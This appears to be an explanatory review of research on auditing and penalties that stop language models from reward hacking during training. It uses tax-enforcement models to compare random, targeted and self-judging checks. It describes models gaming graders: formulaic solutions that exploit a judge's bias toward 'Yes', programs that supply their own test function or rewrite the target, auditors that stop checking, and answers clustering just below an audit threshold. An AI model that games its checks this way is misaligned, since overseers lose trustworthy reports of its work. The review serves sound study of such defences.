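A larger penalty makes the solver more honest at first. The auditor then finds fewer errors and checks less, until cheating becomes as attractive as before. In the end, the solver is no more honest and more of its errors go unnoticed. Rewarding the auditor more for each error it catches does make the solver more honest, because the auditor keeps checking even when errors are rare.

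Agarwal and colleagues take this result, known as the paradox of penalties, from earlier work on inspections. Laboratory experiments with people support only part of it. Inspectors check less when penalties are higher, but offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

The paradox also disappears if the auditor can't cut back. The Danish tax authority set its audit rates in advance for the experiment, and a developer can write a fixed rate into the training code. The developer then has to keep paying for audits that find almost nothing. But a fixed rate doesn't guarantee careful work, since an AI auditor might still learn to approve everything. Agarwal and colleagues mention a theoretical remedy by David Rahman, in which whoever employs the monitor occasionally arranges a violation to test whether the monitor reports it. A developer could do this by giving the auditor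 some answers already known to be wrong.

### Training both models on programming problems

Agarwal and colleagues wanted the solver to be honest with hardly any auditing, but that is not an equilibrium under fixed rewards. The two models may not settle at the mixed equilibrium either, because models that learn from each other can keep cycling around it. But models change gradually, so adjusting the rewards during training might keep them near the desired behaviour. For instance, raising the auditor's reward for catching dishonesty could restore auditing before the solver learns to exploit its absence.

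They tested this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 programming model. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote one short test designed to expose a bug or declined to flag the program. Trusted tests showed whether the program worked. In each of 80 rounds, they used GRPO to train the solver and then the auditor.

Before each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards. It favoured sets that had recently given good results on separate problems but kept trying the others. A correct program that the auditor left alone counted as 1, a caught error as 0.5, a refusal as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and a missed error as −1.

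The table shows how often the solver submitted a wrong program, which Agarwal and colleagues call a hallucination.

| Training method | Wrong programs as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The reported 52% reduction compares the last row with the default rewards, the best of the three alternatives.

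Under the rewards of 0 or 1, the auditor kept checking but couldn't deter the solver, because a wrong program earned the solver 0 whether or not the auditor caught it. The default rewards included a penalty of −1 for a caught error, but under them the auditor almost stopped checking. Partway through training, it was declining to flag 99.7% of the time. An uncaught wrong program earned 0.1, the same as a refusal, so the solver had nothing to lose by guessing. If the auditor had caught half of all errors, the solver would have done better to refuse whenever its chance of being right was below about 38%.

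Agarwal and colleagues say that the auditor stopped because correct programs had become common, as their theory predicts. However, about 60% of the solver's responses to the separate test problems were still wrong programs, so many errors remained. The auditor may have stopped because finding them was hard. It lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for a test that didn't run, but nothing for staying silent.

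### Did changing the rewards make the difference?

The controller used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and by the end its estimates of their value were nearly identical. The set used in the default run ranked third. Changing the rewards may have helped even without a good choice among them, but the average reward changed too. Over the whole run, the solver received about 0.17 on average for a refusal and 0.02 for an uncaught wrong program, whereas the default gave 0.1 for both. The solver therefore had a reason to refuse even when the auditor flagged nothing. The experiment did not include a run with rewards fixed at these averages, which could have separated the two effects, and it had only one training run for each method.

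Much of the reduction came from refusing difficult problems. This can be useful, and the solver mostly refused problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had refused, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% when they forced it to answer every problem. A solver trained alone with a small reward for refusing declined 97.5% of the time. It submitted wrong programs in 1% of responses, but correct ones in only 1.5%.

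On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the one trained with rewards of 0 or 1, but it also solved fewer problems overall. By the researchers' scoring, it did worse than the untrained model because it refused too often. The balance it had learned between answering and refusing did not suit the new problems.

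The experiment was easier than self-grading without ground truth, because trusted tests checked every program and determined the rewards. For tasks without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues have proposed, but not tested, sending every answer the auditor flags to a more trusted judge, along with a random sample of the others. An auditor that left errors unflagged would then risk a penalty, much as the Gujarat auditors risked a lower fee.

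### Honest reporters who get convicted

A more trusted judge can also condemn honest answers. Agarwal and colleagues show how this weakens deterrence. If the judge condemns a share *t* of wrong answers and a share *u* of right ones, honesty pays only when

*p*(*t* − *u*)(*r* − *m*) > Ω.

A false conviction weakens deterrence as much as a missed error, because it makes an honest answer less rewarding. In the example with a gap of 2 and an Ω of 0.5, a judge that catches every wrong answer but also marks 38% of right ones as wrong has to check more than 40% of answers instead of 25%.

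That 38% comes from an experiment in Nik Khah's *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026). A language model read the record of a game with two buttons, one of which gave a point. A source had reported the result of each press. After the fourth round, the buttons might have swapped values, the source might have begun to report the opposite of every result, or both. The model also saw an independent record of the true result of one later press. If that record matched the source's report, the source was honest, because a source that had begun to lie would lie every time. The model had to answer with one letter, without writing out any reasoning.

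| Model | Lying source identified | Honest source called a liar, values unchanged | Honest source called a liar, values swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93–94% | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | over 99% | 26% | 48% |

The models nearly always recognized a lie, but they often accused honest sources, even when nothing in the game had changed. Irrelevant details affected these accusations. The Qwen models were less likely to clear an honest source when the independent record concerned the sixth round instead of the fifth. Which letter stood for "honest" mattered more for Llama. When the prompt stated that the source had not begun lying and then added a record that matched its report, Llama still called it a liar 29% of the time.

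Under a strict reading of the rules that Nik Khah set before the experiment, the 58% and both of Llama's figures for honest sources count for less, partly because the models also made mistakes when the prompt contained the answer. The 38% doesn't have this problem, since Qwen2.5-72B made no mistakes in that condition. Newer models, or the same ones with room to reason, might do better. Accusing a source in a game is also a different task from marking an answer wrong, so a judge's false-conviction rate in training could be higher or lower.

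When most reports are honest, wrongly flagging honest ones becomes the main problem. Suppose 950 of 1,000 reports are honest and a judge has the error rates Qwen2.5-72B had when the values were unchanged. It flags all 50 false reports but also 361 honest ones, so 88% of the reports it flags are honest. A developer who measured only the share of false reports caught would give the judge a score of 100%.

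A harsher penalty can make this worse if the model can refuse to answer. Suppose the judge checks every answer and the rewards are the defaults from the programming experiment: 1 for a right answer, −1 for an answer marked wrong and 0.1 for a refusal. If the judge marks 38% of right answers wrong, a solver that is certain of its answer has an expected reward of 0.24 for answering, so it should still answer. Doubling the penalty to −2 lowers that expected reward to −0.14, and the solver does better to refuse even when it is certain.

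In Gujarat, an honest auditor could also look dishonest, because a factory's pollution might change in the ten days before the backcheck. The pay scheme limited how much an auditor could lose this way. It averaged the differences over nine pollutants, and the auditors with the worst results still earned 35,000 rupees per audit, well above the average fee under the old system.

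## How often to check and how hard to penalise, tested in two training experiments

A developer can set both the detection probability, *p*, and the penalty, θ, in the condition for honest reporting, *p*(1 + θ) > 1. Two experiments from 2026 tested these settings in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts imposed no fine and varied how often a judge saw the true answer. Wang and colleagues varied the audit probability and the fine together, keeping their product constant.

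### A policy that judges itself as it learns

Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model wrote six solutions to each problem. The same model, with its current weights, then judged each solution in a separate prompt that contained the problem, the solution and its final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

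A probability of 0.99 gives a reward of −0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69, and a probability of 0.001 gives −6.9. The reward can't rise above zero, but it has no lower limit. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation. The algorithm used here skipped the division, so a very low reward kept its full effect.

Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90% and stayed close to that of a model rewarded from the answer key. Rentschler and Roberts ran this comparison six times. Some of the gain may reflect better formatting instead of better mathematics. The policy had to put a whole number in a box, and the judge had instructions to reject any answer it couldn't find because of formatting. Formatting is easier for a judge to check than arithmetic.

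A frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the changing judge. Frozen judges from two other model families, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, were less reliable. With them, accuracy peaked and then began to fall.

### The collapse under longer training

When Rentschler and Roberts kept training the self-judging policy long after its accuracy had levelled off, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, containing empty claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion or repeating the final answer many times.

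In one problem, Danny's order cost $15 and the minimum for free delivery was $18, so he had to order $3 more food. The policy gave the answer as 12 before calculating anything, put the cost of the order at $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

Rentschler and Roberts think such solutions exploit acquiescence bias, a tendency, known from psychological surveys, to say yes whatever the question. The judge also couldn't reason before answering, because the reward came from the probability of an immediate "Yes". In Zhou's experiments, making the judge commit to its own answer before grading removed most false acceptances.

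A panel of four judges did not prevent the collapse. The judges were the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the reward was the average of their log-probabilities for "Yes". One very low probability reduces this average sharply. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the reward is −1.16, the same as if all four had put it at 0.31. The policy still found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

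Stopping training early would have avoided the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires some problems with known answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer can't replace such outside information by studying the training record more closely. If a checker gives the same verdicts in two cases, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong, training produces the same kind of record in both, and no analysis of that record can tell them apart. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers. A person who reads the solutions, as Rentschler and Roberts did, can notice the problem by using knowledge from outside the record.

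### Showing the judge some true answers

Rentschler and Roberts then included the true answer in the judge's prompt for a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable under extended training when that share was 10%, and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

These checks took away the reward the policy didn't deserve but added no penalty, like making a taxpayer repay evaded tax without a fine. A judge that sees the true answer gives a wrong solution a low probability of "Yes", just as it would if it had spotted the mistake unaided. With θ at zero, the deterrence condition would require a check on every problem, yet checking 1% was nearly enough.

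The logarithmic reward may explain part of this discrepancy, because it can heavily penalise a caught error without a separate penalty. Suppose the judge gives an honest solution a probability of 0.95 and a persuasive wrong one 0.99. The wrong solution's reward is then 0.04 higher when the judge doesn't have the answer. If the judge has the answer and gives the wrong solution a probability of 0.001, its reward is 6.86 lower than the honest one's. Checking 0.6% of problems is then enough to give honest solutions the higher average reward. But if the honest solution gets only 0.5 on unchecked problems, the wrong one's advantage there is 0.68, and the developer has to check about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how 1% could be nearly enough once the policy can solve most problems and the judge gives its good solutions high probabilities.

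The way the checks worked may also have helped, because a true answer applies to all six solutions to a problem. Right solutions therefore gain and wrong ones lose. Checking only one solution can make the uncaught wrong ones look better.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the true answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The judge shares its weights with the policy, so training could also have improved its judgment, but only indirectly, because the updates covered the solutions and not the verdicts. Repeating the experiment with a frozen judge would show whether the judge had to change.

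In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger share of true answers did not prevent a collapse. The experiment rewarded each solution for matching the policy's own most common answer, except on a random 20% of problems, where it used the true answer. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 35.5% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 36.5% with no true answers and 44.6% with true answers for every problem. Training only on the labelled 20% worked better than adding the other 80%, so the policy's own wrong answers did harm that the true ones did not repair.

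The type of error may explain the difference. A persuasive phrase can fool a judge on any problem, so losing reward for it on a few problems makes it less likely on all of them. A wrong majority answer is specific to one problem, so correcting it teaches the model little about others. The rewards also differed. An answer earned 1 if it matched the majority and 0 if it didn't, and the algorithm divided rewards by their standard deviation, which ruled out very large penalties.

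The success with 1% comes from training a model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics, using a single graphics processor, so it may not carry over to other kinds of self-grading.

### Random audits with a fine

Wang and colleagues added a fine. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters against a cheap judge built from the same base model. (Their kinship experiment had found that such a judge gives its relatives a fixed bonus but is no easier to exploit.) The average of two larger reward models served as the trusted score. If *j* is the cheap score and *g* the trusted one, an audited answer earned

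*R* = *g* − *F* · max(0, *j* − *g* − *T*),

where *F* is the fine and *T* the tolerance. Wang and colleagues set the tolerance so that 90% of the starting models' answers fell below it. All scores are in standard deviations.

Suppose an answer has an initial score of 2.5 and a trusted score of 1.5, and the tolerance is 0.5. Without an audit, it earns 2.5. With an audit and a fine multiplier of 5, it earns 1.5 − 5 × 0.5, or −1. With a multiplier of 50, it earns −23.5.

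Wang and colleagues tested three combinations of audit probability and fine, each with a product of 1: 2% with a fine of 50, 5% with a fine of 20, and 20% with a fine of 5. They call this the equal-expected-penalty line. In Becker's model, a risk-neutral offender responds the same way to every point on it.

Pilot runs informed the choice of expected fine. Without audits, the policy received more unearned reward than it did when trained entirely on the trusted score. Expected fines of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 closed 17%, 20% and 44% of this gap. The larger increase at a fine of 1 fits the deterrence condition. When the audit probability *p* is small, the average gain from one more unit of unearned score above the tolerance, 1 − *p*(1 + *F*), is well above zero for the first two fines and just below zero for the third. But three runs of 150 steps are too few to establish a threshold.

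The main runs lasted 600 steps, with 512 answers per step. Because the audits had brought the trusted score into training, Wang and colleagues needed a separate measure of success. They had two Gemma 4 models compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts. The win rate is how often these judges preferred the trained policy's answers. The last column shows how much of the gain in the cheap score the trusted score did not support.

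| Share of answers audited | Fine | Win rate | Trusted score | Unearned share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.666 | 1.67 | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 1.72 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| 5% | None | 0.680 | 1.73 | 0.37 |
| 100% | None | 0.757 | 2.24 | −0.26 |

The negative share in the last row means that the trusted score rose more than the cheap one.

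At the same expected fine, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit probability, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues had decided that an interval entirely above zero would support the view that certainty deters better than severity, and that one entirely within 0.03 of zero would be consistent with Becker's model.

Nearly all of this improvement, however, came between 2% and 5%. The further rise of 0.005 between 5% and 20% is much smaller than the variation among the three runs at 5%, which had a standard deviation of 0.019. The trusted score, by contrast, was almost the same at 2% and 5% and rose only at 20%.

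Two methods that needed no audits did worse than the unaudited policy. Penalising long answers lowered the win rate to 0.604. Using the lower of the scores from two cheap judges of different families lowered it to 0.614, so a panel of judges again did poorly.

### Does certainty deter, or does training cope badly with rare fines?

In Becker's model, more certain punishment can deter more than harsher punishment only if offenders like risk. This assumption fits the policy poorly, because standard training raises the average reward and gives no weight to risk, as Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *TAP*. If the policy had learned perfectly from its average reward, equal average incentives should have produced equal results.

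But the average incentives varied along the line. Wang and colleagues kept the expected fine constant, while more frequent audits made a model more likely to lose the unearned reward. With *pF* = 1, each additional unit of unearned score above the tolerance lowers the average reward by *p*. The table shows this and two other differences, calculated from the design of the experiment.

| Audit probability | Fine | Average effect of one more unearned unit | Groups of eight answers with no audit | Standard deviation of the fine, per unit above the tolerance |
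|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | −0.02 | 85% | 7.0 |
| 5% | 20 | −0.05 | 66% | 4.4 |
| 20% | 5 | −0.20 | 17% | 2.0 |

Inflation above the tolerance lowers reward by ten times as much on average with frequent audits as with rare ones. Inflation below the tolerance raises it in every case, though by less at 20%. Some of the advantage of frequent audits may therefore be ordinary deterrence from a stronger incentive, which would not contradict Becker.

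Auditing more often also replaces more of the model's own scores with trusted ones, which could improve the answers even without a fine. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing 5% of answers without fining any. The win rate was 0.014 higher than with no audits, and 0.043 higher when they added the fine of 20. They concluded that deterrence accounts for most of the effect.

That conclusion is reasonable at 5%, but they ran no such control at 20%, where four times as many answers get the trusted score. If the benefit grew in proportion, it would be 0.056, more than the total improvement of 0.048 at that rate. The benefit must level off at some point, since using the trusted score for every answer added only 0.091. A run with 20% audits and no fines would show how much the fine of 5 contributed.

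Wang and colleagues attribute part of the result to noise. Their algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the other seven answers to the same prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose eight equally inflated answers would each earn 1, but an audit reduces one to −27. The caught answer gets an advantage of −28, and the other seven each get +4, though they are no better. These accidental gains and losses even out over many updates, but a single update can be badly wrong. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at a 2% audit rate, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits.

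The unearned share of the gain gives some support to this explanation. The rare, heavy fines cut it from 0.41 to 0.20, about as much as the fines at 5% did, and the trusted score did not fall. So the heavy fines did discourage unearned reward, but the policy did not gain a higher win rate, as might happen if a few extreme updates disrupted the rest of its learning.

### Rare corrections in other experiments

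Rare checks can work when the correction is large enough. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Rui Wang (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to solve short arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy reward came from an estimate of whether the model's answer was correct, and half from agreeing with the classmate.

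| Reward | Answers checked | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap reward only | None | 0.32 |
| True result replaces the cheap reward when checked | 5% | 0.32 |
| True result replaces the cheap reward when checked | 20% | 0.45 |
| Correction multiplied by 1/*p* | 5% | 0.97 |
| True result only | 100% | 0.98 |

Simple replacement failed because copying still earned a higher average reward than honesty. Suppose the estimate is the same for a correct answer and a copied wrong one. Copying then earns 0.5 more than honesty without a check and 1 less with one. Honesty earns more on average only if *p* is greater than 0.5(1 − *p*), which means checking more than a third of the answers, and both tested rates were lower.

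The method in the fourth row multiplies the difference between the true result and the proxy reward by 1/*p*, or 20 when *p* is 5%. A wrong answer with a proxy reward of 0.9 receives 0.9 − 20 × 0.9, or −17.1, if a check catches it. Averaged over checked and unchecked cases, its reward is exactly zero, which is the true result for a wrong answer. In the tax model's terms, θ is 19 and *p*(1 + θ) is exactly 1. The method also raises the reward when a check finds that an answer was underrated, which a fine does not do.

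The model learned more slowly, with an average accuracy over training of 0.94, compared with 0.97 when every answer was checked against the true result. By the end, a severe correction on 5% of answers worked nearly as well as checking them all, although each method had only three runs and building the cheap reward had already required 4,096 checked answers. The rare fines in the experiment by Wang and colleagues might also have done better with more training, but nobody has tested this.

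On a harder task, noise did more lasting damage. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared corrections scaled by 1/*p* with a less random method that had the same audit budget. Both stopped reward hacking, but the scaled corrections left accuracy on new problems 6 to 12 percentage points lower, a gap that weaker deterrence can't explain.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) compared random penalties with a fixed one more directly. A model was given mathematics problems and could answer "I don't know". The penalty for a wrong answer varied at random between 0 and 10, and the prompt stated its value. The model declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but the rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 among models trained separately on each penalty. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the random ones, did slightly better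 than the one trained with varying penalties. The study suggests that the variation acted partly as noise in training. The Uruguayan firms also responded little to the size of the penalty they read about, though presumably for different reasons.

With ordinary GRPO, making a penalty larger can have almost no effect, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts. Dong and colleagues tested this with AI agents on tasks that contained a rare hidden danger. Checking for the danger slightly reduced the reward every time, while acting directly usually succeeded. When they multiplied the penalties by 4 and by 8, the agents still rarely checked, and most of the dangerous cases still ended in harm. Groups in which nothing went wrong contained no penalties, and training on them still reinforced acting directly.

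Dong and colleagues had more success when they changed the algorithm to give the worst outcomes in each group much more weight. This made training more risk-averse, so a rare disaster counted for more than its effect on the average. For Qwen3-8B, harm in the dangerous cases of one test fell from 31% before training to zero, whereas ordinary GRPO raised it to 86%. On another test, their method reduced harm only from 92% to 67%.

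These results make it doubtful that "certainty beats severity" describes how the policy responds to punishment in general. Fines did reduce unearned reward in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but the advantage of frequent audits could come from the stronger average incentive, more use of the trusted score, less noise, or a combination of these. An experiment could isolate the effect of noise by training on each answer's average reward over the two possibilities, audit and no audit. This would remove the randomness while keeping the incentive the same, but it would save nothing in practice because every answer would need a trusted score.

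### Targeted audits and answers just below the threshold

Wang and colleagues also tried auditing suspicious answers instead of random ones. They compared the cheap judge's score with that of a judge from another model family, and audited every answer that the cheap judge scored higher by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to select 5% of the starting model's answers, and used a fine of 20.

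Targeted audits achieved a win rate of 0.731, compared with 0.709 for random audits at 5%, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.010 to 0.053. Targeting also used more audits than planned, because the two judges disagreed more as the policy changed, which raised the audit rate to about 8%. Per audit, the two methods improved the win rate by almost the same amount. With targeted audits, the trusted score was 1.67, no higher than without audits, so the measures of quality again gave conflicting results.

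If the audit threshold is fixed, answers below it are never audited and keep their original scores. Answers above it are always audited and lose any unearned reward, with a fine if that excess is above the tolerance. Training can therefore favour answers just under the threshold. Economists call the equivalent pattern in tax data bunching. For example, self-employed Danes clustered at the income where the top tax rate began.

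To look for bunching, Wang and colleagues counted the answers at each level of judge disagreement near the threshold. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts outside a narrow window just below the threshold, then compared the count inside the window with the number predicted from the curve. Under targeted audits, there were 3.7% more answers in the window than predicted, with an interval from 0.1% to 7.5%. Under random audits, which have no threshold, the excess was 0.1%.

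The difference between the two was 3.6%, with an interval from −0.2% to 7.6%, so it could be due to chance. The effect is small in any case, at about 37 extra answers for every 1,000 the curve predicted in the window. The policy also triggered more audits over time, which rules out successful evasion on a large scale.

The experiment used one pairing of policy and judge, English prompts and two or three runs per condition. All the policies and low-compute judges in the study had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. A larger policy might learn to stay below a threshold more reliably, or might learn to raise the second judge's score as well, which would hide an inflated score without improving the answer. The trusted score also came from reward models, so an audited answer could still keep undeserved reward if those models overrated it.

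## Which answers to check, and what reward a caught answer should get

A developer who can check only a third of a model's answers has to decide which third, and what reward to give an answer found to be wrong. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues found that either choice can determine whether cheating dies out or spreads.

### A cheap test and a costly one

Li and colleagues used two programming environments in which models had already learned to cheat. In the first, the policy solves problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. A test that takes few resources to run checks the policy's program, but if the policy supplies its own function for running the tests, the test uses that function. In the second, Countdown-Code, the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. It writes the target in the same file as its solution, so it can pass by changing the target.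 A test that takes more resources exposes both tricks.

An answer that passes the quick test earns a reward *a*, and a well-formed answer that fails it earns a lower reward *b*. In LeetCode, *a* is 3.5 and *b* is 0.5. A false pass is an answer that passes the quick test but fails the thorough one. Li and colleagues assume that every correct answer passes the quick test, so they use the thorough test only on answers that pass the quick one.

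The quick test is a program, so the policy is not grading its own answers. But GRPO uses only the rewards, whatever their source, so the same arithmetic applies when the policy accepts or rejects its own answers.

### Where a false pass gains most

Suppose *k* of the *K* answers in a group pass, and the rest earn *b*. The average reward is *b* + (*a* − *b*)*k*/*K*, so a passing answer is (*a* − *b*)(*K* − *k*)/*K* above average. The standard deviation is (*a* − *b*)√[*k*(*K* − *k*)/(*K*(*K* − 1))]. Dividing the first by the second gives the advantage of a pass:

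√[(*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*)/(*Kk*)].

The values of *a* and *b* cancel out, so only the number of passes matters. The table shows the result for groups of 16 answers, the size used for LeetCode.

| Passes in the group | Advantage of each pass | Checks needed to cover all passes | Combined advantage of the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 1 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 8 | 7.75 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 15 | 3.75 |

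An answer that is the only pass in its group scores far above the group's average, while an answer that is one of 15 passes scores close to it. If all the passes are false, 15 checks can expose either the only pass in each of 15 groups, with a combined advantage of about 56, or all 15 passes in one group, with a combined advantage of 3.75.

Li and colleagues therefore check the groups with the fewest passes first, and check every pass in a chosen group. They stop when they use up the budget, which is a fixed share of all passes in the batch. Suppose four groups have 1, 3, 8 and 12 passes and the budget is a third of the 24 passes, or 8 checks. The first two groups use four checks. The third needs eight but only four remain, so they check it with a probability of one half, which keeps the average number of checks at eight.

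They prove that this order leaves the least total advantage on false passes in a single update, among methods that check whole groups, choose them by the number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a check is worth at least as much in a group with few passes as in one with many. That assumption could fail if the only pass in a group were usually a right answer to a hard problem. But in the first five steps of LeetCode training, 55% to 63% of the checks under this method found a false pass, compared with 44% to 46% when groups were checked in random order.

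### Removing the reward or reversing it

The obvious reward for a caught false pass is *b*, the same as for any other failure. The table shows the effect on a LeetCode group with four false passes and 12 honest failures.

| Treatment of the false passes | Their reward | Their advantage | Advantage of the honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.5 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| Reward removed | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
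| Reward reversed | −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

With the second treatment, all 16 answers earn the same reward, so the group has no effect on training and doesn't discourage cheating. False passes in unchecked groups are still rewarded. The third treatment uses Li and colleagues' reflected penalty, 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below *b* as *a* is above it. This penalty exactly reverses the advantages, so training makes the false passes less likely. In the tax model, removing the reward is like collecting the evaded tax without a fine, and the reflected penalty adds a fine equal to the evaded tax (θ = 1).

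Even the reflected penalty has no effect if all 16 answers are false passes, because they all earn −2.5 and there is no better answer for GRPO to compare them with.

The penalty made a large difference in LeetCode. Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. When they only removed the reward for caught answers, 46.4% of answers in the last ten of 40 steps were false passes, no better than the 42.5% with eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, the share was 0.04%. Even when they checked every pass, removing the reward left 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% false passes in three runs, while the reflected penalty left none. One likely reason that removing the reward did not reliably stop the cheating is that some right answers also contained the trick and kept their full reward, so training continued to reinforce it.

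Rentschler and Roberts prevented a collapse without adding a fine, but their logarithmic reward could already fall very low when a judge saw the true answer.

### Why a larger fine stops working

Under ordinary GRPO, there is a limit to how strongly a fine can discourage an answer. Suppose one answer in a group of *K* receives an extremely negative reward *R*, and the others receive ordinary rewards. The group's average is then about *R*/*K*, which puts the fined answer about |*R*|(*K* − 1)/*K* below it. The standard deviation is about |*R*|/√*K*. Dividing one by the other gives an advantage of

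−(*K* − 1)/√*K*.

The fine cancels out. Li and colleagues prove that no advantage can be lower than this value, which is −3.75 in a group of 16 and −2.47 in a group of eight. The advantage of each other answer approaches 1/√*K*, or +0.25 in a group of 16, whether or not the answer is honest.

Very large penalties on single answers can therefore reward the false passes that go uncaught. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues checked a random 28% of passes and scaled each correction by 1/*p*, so a caught false pass earned −5.94. In a group with four honest failures and four false passes, one of them caught, the advantages are −2.42 for the caught answer, +0.59 for each uncaught false pass and +0.17 for each honest failure. At the end of training, 19.1% of answers were still false passes. When the researchers stopped dividing the advantages by the standard deviation, the share fell to 0.8%.

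The cap also means that a small penalty can work as well as a large one. If every false pass is caught in a group like the one in the table, any reward below *b* reverses the advantages almost exactly. In one run, Li and colleagues replaced the LeetCode penalty of −2.5 with −0.25, and false passes still almost disappeared.

A heavier penalty could not make up for too few checks. With a budget for checking 20% of passes, the standard method ended with less than 0.3% false passes in two runs, but with a 10% budget it ended with 40% and 45%. Lowering the reward for a caught answer to −11.5 at the 10% budget reduced false passes to 2% midway through training, but they rose to 10% by the end and to 45% when training continued. At the same budget, Li and colleagues reduced false passes to 0.04% by first calculating the advantages and then multiplying the change caused by a check by 3.1. The cap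 did not limit this multiplication because it came after the division by the standard deviation. This approach used a third of the checks that the method had used at a budget of 33%.

### Targeted and random checks in LeetCode

In their main LeetCode experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B from a point where 24% of its answers were false passes. Every method in the table except the first used the reflected penalty, and the middle three had a budget of 33% of passes. The ranges cover three runs.

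| Which passes were checked | False passes in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53% |
| Random single passes | 46–56% |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |
| All | 0% |

The targeted method also needed only about half as many checks as either random method. It checked a share of the answers that passed, so it made fewer checks as cheating disappeared. Random checks left cheating worthwhile, and the extra false passes meant more answers to check.

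The tax model predicts that random checks won't deter false passes here. A false pass earns 1.52 on average (a 67% chance of 3.5 and a 33% chance of −2.5), while an honest failure earns 0.5. With a penalty equal to the gain, *p*(1 + θ) is 0.66, below the 1 needed for deterrence, so the developer would have to check more than half of the passes at random. Targeting had the same effect with fewer checks because it caught every false pass in the groups where passing was worth the most.

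Wang and colleagues found random and targeted audits equally efficient. However, their random audits already satisfied this condition, with *p*(1 + *F*) at 1.05, and their targeted audits focused on disagreements between two judges rather than groups with few passes.

The targeted method mostly turned the LeetCode policy's false passes into honest failures, without making it noticeably better at programming. After training with groups in random order, the policy used the trick of writing its own test function in 84% to 95% of answers, far more often than it produced false passes, because many of those answers were right anyway. On new problems, it wrote the function about equally often whether they were easy or hard, but false passes made up 2% of its answers to the easiest third and 32% of those to the hardest third. A developer who looked only for wrong answers on easy problems would have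 missed most of the cheating.

Li and colleagues could often predict the result before training. They took about 1,000 prompts and calculated the total advantage that false passes would receive under a given method of checking. If the total was negative, they predicted that cheating would almost disappear. Their predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction in advance. The size of the total was a poorer guide. One method produced a more negative total than the standard method but ended with more false passes (48% compared with 31%).

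### Accuracy in Countdown-Code

Several methods nearly eliminated cheating in Countdown-Code, but the resulting policies differed in how well they did arithmetic. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with groups of eight answers and a budget of 28% of passes. The table shows rates over the last ten steps for one run of each method, all with the reflected penalty.

| Method | False passes | Right answers | Checks used |
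|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | 0.1% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
| Whole groups in random order | 50.1% | 40.4% | 2,368 |
| Random single passes, rewards scaled up | 0.8% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
| Random groups, advantages scaled up | 2.2% | 39.8% | 1,429 |
| Advantages scaled up, more checks where few answers pass | 0.3% | 44.7% | 1,498 |
| Every pass checked | 0.1% | 48.1% | 5,089 |

The three scaled methods multiply corrections by 1/*p*. The method in the third row scales the reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. Those in the fourth and fifth rows scale the advantages of a whole group. On average, both kinds of scaling give a false pass the same advantage it would get if every answer were checked.

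On 1,000 new problems, random groups with scaled advantages scored 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points lower than the fewest-passes-first method across three runs. Random single passes with scaled rewards did about as badly, scoring 6 to 12 points lower. Some of the weaker policies' answers were cut off at the length limit, but letting them finish produced hardly any more correct answers.

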